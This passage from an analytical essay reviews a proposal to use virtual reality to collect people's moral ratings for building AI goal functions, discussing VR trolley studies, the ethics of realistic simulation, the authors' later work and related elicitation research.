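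Ramirez's main example is Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which volunteers obeyed instructions to give an actor what they believed were dangerous electric shocks. People who hear about the experiments rarely predict that they would obey. In 2006, Mel Slater repeated the experiment with a virtual victim, and Ramirez takes the result as evidence that behaviour in VR resembles real behaviour more closely than people's predictions do.

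This is probably the best available evidence for VR as a predictor, but Slater's participants knew that the victim was virtual, which gave them a good reason to continue that Milgram's volunteers lacked. The two groups may therefore have behaved alike for different reasons. In the trolley experiments, too, someone may push a virtual man because he isn't real. We would expect a higher rate of pushing in VR whether immersion reveals how people would really act or makes killing feel like a game.

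Comparing VR with text cannot show which is more accurate without a third group who experience the real event. Researchers cannot stage a fatal trolley accident, but they could have a professional driver overtake cyclists on a closed track, close enough to be unpleasant but not dangerous. One group would read about the pass, another would experience it in VR and a third would ride on the track, and all would rate it from −10 to 10. Suppose the readers average 1, the VR riders −8 and the track riders −3. VR would then have moved the ratings in the right direction but too far, leaving them 5 points from the track riders' average, compared with 4 points for text. If the readers and VR riders then rode on the track too, researchers could see which group's first ratings better predicted their own reactions.

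Even a perfect match would not show whether a frightened cyclist judges the driver fairly. Researchers could also ask the riders a week later whether they stand by their ratings, and whether they would rate the pass the same way after seeing it from the car.

Results from one simulation may not carry over to another, because they depend on details of the design. Ramirez distinguishes between *perspectival fidelity*, how closely a simulation reproduces the point of view of someone in the situation, and *context-realism*, how plausible the situation seems. He finds that several of the best-known experiments fall short by these measures. In the experiment by Patil and colleagues, participants looked down on the rail yard and went through eight dilemmas in quick succession, and the surviving characters stood motionless as others died. In the experiment by Francis and colleagues, the idea of pushing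 came from a voice rather than the participant's own reasoning, which reduced both perspectival fidelity and context-realism.

Viewpoint can also change people's feelings without changing their choices. Pucci and Gagliardi describe an experiment with 15 people who felt more agitated, more negative and more responsible when they drove the virtual car themselves than when they rode in a self-driving one, but favoured minimising harm in both roles. In another experiment, with 17 people, avatars that resembled the participants increased physical arousal but had no significant effect on how often they chose the harmful action. Samples this small could easily miss a modest effect on choices. Aliman and Kester's check before deployment adds up feelings from moment to moment, so the avatar's appearance could change the result even if it changed nobody's choices.

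### How far realism can go

More realistic simulations might give better predictions, but they could also do more harm. Ramirez and his colleague Scott LaBarge propose an "equivalence principle", which says that if it would be wrong to put someone through an experience in reality, it is also wrong to do so in a simulation that they treat as if it were real. *The Ethics of Realism in Virtual and Augmented Reality* (Slater et al., 2020) considers the dangers of scenes that people can hardly tell from reality.

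Ramirez and LaBarge (2020) go further and argue that researchers should not simulate the footbridge dilemma at all. They object that the simulation risks traumatizing participants and teaches them to see another person's body as a tool for solving a problem. Jon Rueda disputes their argument in *Hit by the Virtual Trolley* (2022). The written dilemma can also lead people to think this way, so the objection applies to VR in particular only if immersion has a stronger or more lasting influence. Researchers have not yet established this, and Pucci and Gagliardi call for long-term studies of repeated exposure. Such studies would matter for augmented utilitarianism because its regular revisions could expose the same people to distressing scenes repeatedly.

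The equivalence principle readily allows simulations of a cautious overtaking manoeuvre or a missed school run, but it is much harder to satisfy for the outcomes that motivated the framework, such as a secret genocide. A realistic simulation of genocide could traumatise the raters, and if it were made mild enough to be safe, their reactions might differ from how they would react to the real thing.

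Consent procedures reduce the danger but can distort the ratings. Cecchini and colleagues warned the students in the 360-degree room that the scenes might upset them and reminded them that they could leave. Any society using the method would have to offer the same choice. Suppose eight of ten participants would rate a simulation 2 and the other two would rate it −9, giving an average of −0.2. If those two become distressed and leave before rating it, the average rises to 2 and the scenario looks acceptable.

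## Reception and the authors' later work

Nobody seems to have built the elicitation procedure, including Aliman, Kester and Werkhoven. Other researchers seem to have published no substantial discussion of "XR for Augmented Utilitarianism". This is weak evidence against the idea, since a three-page workshop paper is easy to miss and the longer companion papers explain the framework better.

Aliman and Kester cited the paper in their 2020 article on fake worlds in VR but not in *Moral programming*, which cites six other works by Aliman. Outside researchers have cited some of their other work on VR. *The Dark Side of Perceptual Manipulations in Virtual Reality* (2022), for example, cites a later paper of theirs on malicious uses of VR, a separate topic from collecting moral ratings.

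Other researchers have engaged more with augmented utilitarianism as a whole, mostly as collaborators. Eckersley discussed the impossibility theorems with Aliman and Kester, and Bart Wernaart, who edited the book that contains *Moral programming*, later wrote a chapter with them. None of this was an independent test of the framework.

The workshop where the XR paper appeared had a second edition. AIVR (2020), the IEEE conference on AI and VR, lists Aliman and Kester among its organisers, with Ana-Despina Tudor of London College of Communication. Doris Aschenbrenner and colleagues presented a paper there on a related use of VR, in which VR scenarios are part of responsible innovation for workplaces where people and robots make things together. Aliman and Kester's paper that day was about disinformation (AIVR, 2020).

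### From rating futures to resisting deepfakes

Aliman's 2020 doctoral thesis, *Hybrid Cognitive-Affective Strategies for AI Safety*, lists ten groups of strategies, one of which is virtual reality frameworks and another augmented utilitarianism with its ethical goal functions. The thesis therefore keeps both parts of the XR proposal, but its abstract does not connect them or mention using VR to collect ratings. Utrecht University's *PhD defence* announcement, which names Werkhoven as a supervisor, calls the thesis "theoretical and analytical". The thesis's detailed example is the control of autonomous vehicles.

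The thesis also changes what a goal function is supposed to achieve. It distinguishes Type II systems, which can consciously create and understand explanations, from Type I systems, which cannot. Aliman classes humans as Type II and all existing AI as Type I. According to the thesis's "AI safety paradox", nobody can both fully control a system and share values with it. People could agree on values with a Type II AI but not control it in the long run, while a Type I AI could be controlled but would never understand their values. In 2019, Aliman and Kester had presented ethical goal functions as a method of value alignment, but in *Moral programming* they present these functions as a way to control a tool.

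The paradox is too absolute, since an employer can share many values with an employee and still limit what the employee may do. But the elicitation procedure doesn't depend on the paradox, because engineers could build the same function from the same ratings whether they called the result alignment or control.

The two VR security papers are further from the original purpose. In *Malicious Design in AIVR, Falsehood and Cybersecurity-oriented Immersive Defenses*, Aliman and Kester (2020) consider immersive journalism, which places the viewer inside a news event. Someone could fill such a report with deepfakes, AI-generated media that pass for real recordings. Aliman and Kester suggest developing defences through immersive design fictions, which show people part of an imagined future to help them think about its consequences.

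This later work keeps the 2019 paper's idea of letting people explore events that have not happened, but uses it to produce defences instead of a utility function. That makes the exercise easier to evaluate, because researchers can attack a defence and see whether it holds. No similar test can show that a cyclist's anger at a close pass is the right moral response.

In *VR, Deepfakes and Epistemic Security* (2022), Aliman and Kester propose VR as a testbed for training people to deal with deepfakes. Epistemic security here means protecting a society's ability to tell reliable information from falsehood. They also propose using AI and deepfakes to help people imagine new threats, with machine-written text as the main example. The paper offers a theoretical basis for this research, and its abstract reports no trial. Researchers could run a fairly simple one by training one group in VR and another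 on a screen, then counting how many fake texts each group spots a month later.

The programme of the 2021 Ethics in XR Workshop includes a talk by Kester on whether we can escape "epistemic dizziness", Aliman and Kester's term for the fact that one could always be wrong. Utrecht University also lists a 2025 chapter by Kester, Wernaart and Aliman called "The moral programming of XR, and what we can learn from the AI experience". The title suggests that the chapter applies lessons from AI to the ethics of XR, whereas the 2019 paper proposed using XR for the ethics of AI. The ethics of XR itself is a more familiar concern in the field. For example, *Consideration of Human Values in Extended Reality*, a systematic review, examines which human values XR research has explored, with the aim of designing better experiences for users.

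### Augmented utilitarianism as an interface

*Moral programming* is the fullest later account of the framework. It starts from what Aliman and Kester call the moral chunking problem. People pick out the morally relevant parts of an event without effort, much as fluent speakers hear separate words in a stream of sound, but for an AI system someone has to specify those parts in advance.

Their answer has four elements: the perceiver, the agent, the action and the patient (whoever the action is done to). When the self-driving car overtakes Ines, the car is the agent, the close pass is the action and Ines is the patient. Tom, watching from the passenger seat, is a perceiver but not a patient. In the earlier VR example, everyone rode the bicycle, so each rater was both perceiver and patient. Separating the two roles would let a society record both how the pass feels to the cyclist and how it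 looks to other people.

All four elements are optional. A society could specify only features of the action, as a deontologist might, or only effects on the patient. It could also write its moral model as a set of rules or a knowledge graph (a network of linked facts) instead of a utility function. Augmented utilitarianism becomes a template for many ethical frameworks, and a society can fill it in without asking anyone to rate a simulated event.

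The form restricts which moral views an AI system may follow, so it is less neutral than it sounds. Aliman and Kester require the framework to flag known formal inconsistencies, and they rule out conventional utility functions for high-stakes systems because of the impossibility theorems. A society of classical utilitarians would therefore have to change its theory before submitting it. There may be good safety reasons for this restriction.

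Including the perceiver also leaves open which reactions the model should respect. *Moral programming* cites a 2019 study by Liu and colleagues in which people judged crashes involving self-driving cars as more severe than similar crashes involving human drivers, whatever the cause. It also mentions evidence that people can judge a moral event with more detachment when they encounter it in a second language. The first difference could reflect a considered view about machines, but the second looks more like an incidental effect of the language used. A society could record both effects using the four elements, but it would still have to decide which one to correct.

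Simulation still has a role in the chapter. Aliman and Kester suggest running competing moral models in simulation environments, including "adversarial" models built to depart from the user's current values. Seeing what such a model does could help people refine their own views. Aliman and Kester also suggest supporting society's regular revisions with small experiments in synthetic environments, but they do not propose that people experience a future in VR and rate it.

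*Moral programming* considers monitoring people's feelings while the AI system is running, instead of recording their reactions to a simulation beforehand. The measurements would be people's ratings of how pleasant they feel and physiological signs of agitation, which engineers could feed into the moral model in real time. Aliman and Kester offer this as a response to the "no-body problem", their name for AI systems whose moral models take no account of human bodies.

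Live signals avoid the question of whether a simulation feels like the real event, but they arrive late. A sensor on Ines's wrist would register alarm when the car was already beside her, too late for it to give her more room, though it could give more to the next cyclist. Continuous monitoring also requires people to share intimate data, and Aliman and Kester acknowledge the risks to privacy and security.

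### Eckersley's uncertain objectives

*Moral programming* presents Eckersley's proposal as the other main way to avoid the impossibility theorems. An ordinary utility function produces a total order, which ranks every option against every other. Eckersley would replace this with a partial order, which leaves some pairs of options unranked, or with a probability distribution over several total orders.

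The conflicting intuitions about populations A, A+ and Z show how the probabilistic version works. Each of the following rankings satisfies two of the three:

| Ranking, best first | Probability | Intuition it violates |
|---|---|---|
| Z, A+, A | 1/3 | A is better than Z |
| A, Z, A+ | 1/3 | A+ is no worse than A |
| A+, A, Z | 1/3 | Z is better than A+ |

With these invented probabilities, the system gives each intuition a two-thirds chance of being right without contradicting itself. But if it always moved to the population that was probably better than the present one, it would cycle from A to A+ to Z and back to A. The uncertainty describes the conflict accurately, but the system needs a further rule for deciding what to do.

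A partial order avoids the circle by making fewer comparisons. The system might rank Z above A+ and leave A unranked against both. It could keep only one of the three intuitions, because any two together contradict the third. To choose between A and another population, it would have to ask a human.

Aliman and Kester accept uncertainty as a rough tool if the system refers uncertain decisions to a human. They object to letting the system resolve the uncertainty by itself after deployment, because this would blur who was responsible for the decision and exclude the public from making it. They compare it to throwing crooked dice. But a system need not choose at random. It could look for an option that isn't terrible under any of its rankings, and the designers could answer for that rule as they would for any other. Asking a human is also impractical for a car with two seconds to react.

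Their other objections are weaker. They argue that a person may reasonably act against their own moral probabilities, perhaps to test them, and that this leads to contradictions when an AI system uses such probabilities. But a willingness to experiment does not make a probability incoherent, since a system can assign value to what it would learn. They also argue that people can resolve moral uncertainty by inventing a new option and that the AI systems of 2022 could not, which is harder to defend for the strongest systems of 2026.

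Eckersley's approach could use the ratings that Aliman and Kester wanted to collect. Adding the scores from the VR ride hides the split between Ines and the other two riders. A partial order based only on unanimous preferences would instead leave the two policies unranked, which would signal to the system that the public had not settled the matter.

### Comparable work in 2025 and 2026

The idea of collecting data on feelings in immersive VR has reappeared in affective computing, which develops systems that recognise and respond to emotion. In *Teleology-Driven Affective Computing*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose a "dataverse" of personal emotional events. It would combine VR experiences with experience sampling, in which researchers ask people about their feelings during daily life. The records would track a person's beliefs, goals, actions and outcomes over time, so that an AI system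 could work out what causes that person's feelings and support their long-term well-being.

This is also a proposal rather than a finished system. Unlike the 2019 procedure, it has the AI infer each person's concerns from data, while Aliman and Kester want a society to write its goals down. Combining VR with daily life could address a weakness in their method, since samples from a year of real commuting could correct the impression left by a short simulated drive.

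Yin and colleagues also describe measurement problems that would affect any attempt to add up feelings during a simulation. People hide their emotions, so their faces and voices can mislead. Physiological signals are harder to control, but models trained on one dataset of brain recordings often fail on another that used different devices and experiments. Recognising an emotion also does not identify its cause. If Ines's heart races during the virtual ride, the cause may be the close pass or just a dislike of wearing a headset.

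Researchers have also built explicit utility functions from people's answers to ordinary on-screen questions. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes a system that learns how much weight each participant gives to different factors in heart transplant policy. Each participant's function is a weighted sum, much like Aliman and Kester's formula for a whole society. Participants then answered ten more random questions to test how well their functions predicted new judgments.

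Aliman and Kester's procedure has no equivalent check on individual raters. They could add one by fitting a function to someone's ratings of twenty simulated events and using it to predict that person's ratings of ten more. The transplant study also had participants who left early. They gave up after 8.3 questions on average, and the researchers excluded them.

The transplant researchers also used language models to predict participants' answers. The models did better when given the fitted function along with the person's earlier answers and any written explanations. Combining a fitted function with written explanations may therefore work better than using either alone.

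The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 mainly explains, in ordinary language, why Claude should act in certain ways, though it keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. Anthropic uses it in training but doesn't give the model an explicit utility function that scores every option. In 2022, Aliman and Kester considered morality expressed in natural language "neither machine-understandable nor machine-readable", one of their reasons for wanting a formal model. Language models have weakened that argument, but natural language is still ambiguous. An instruction to overtake considerately, for example, doesn't specify how much distance a car should leave. If a utility function includes passing distance, an outsider can calculate which manoeuvre the car should prefer.
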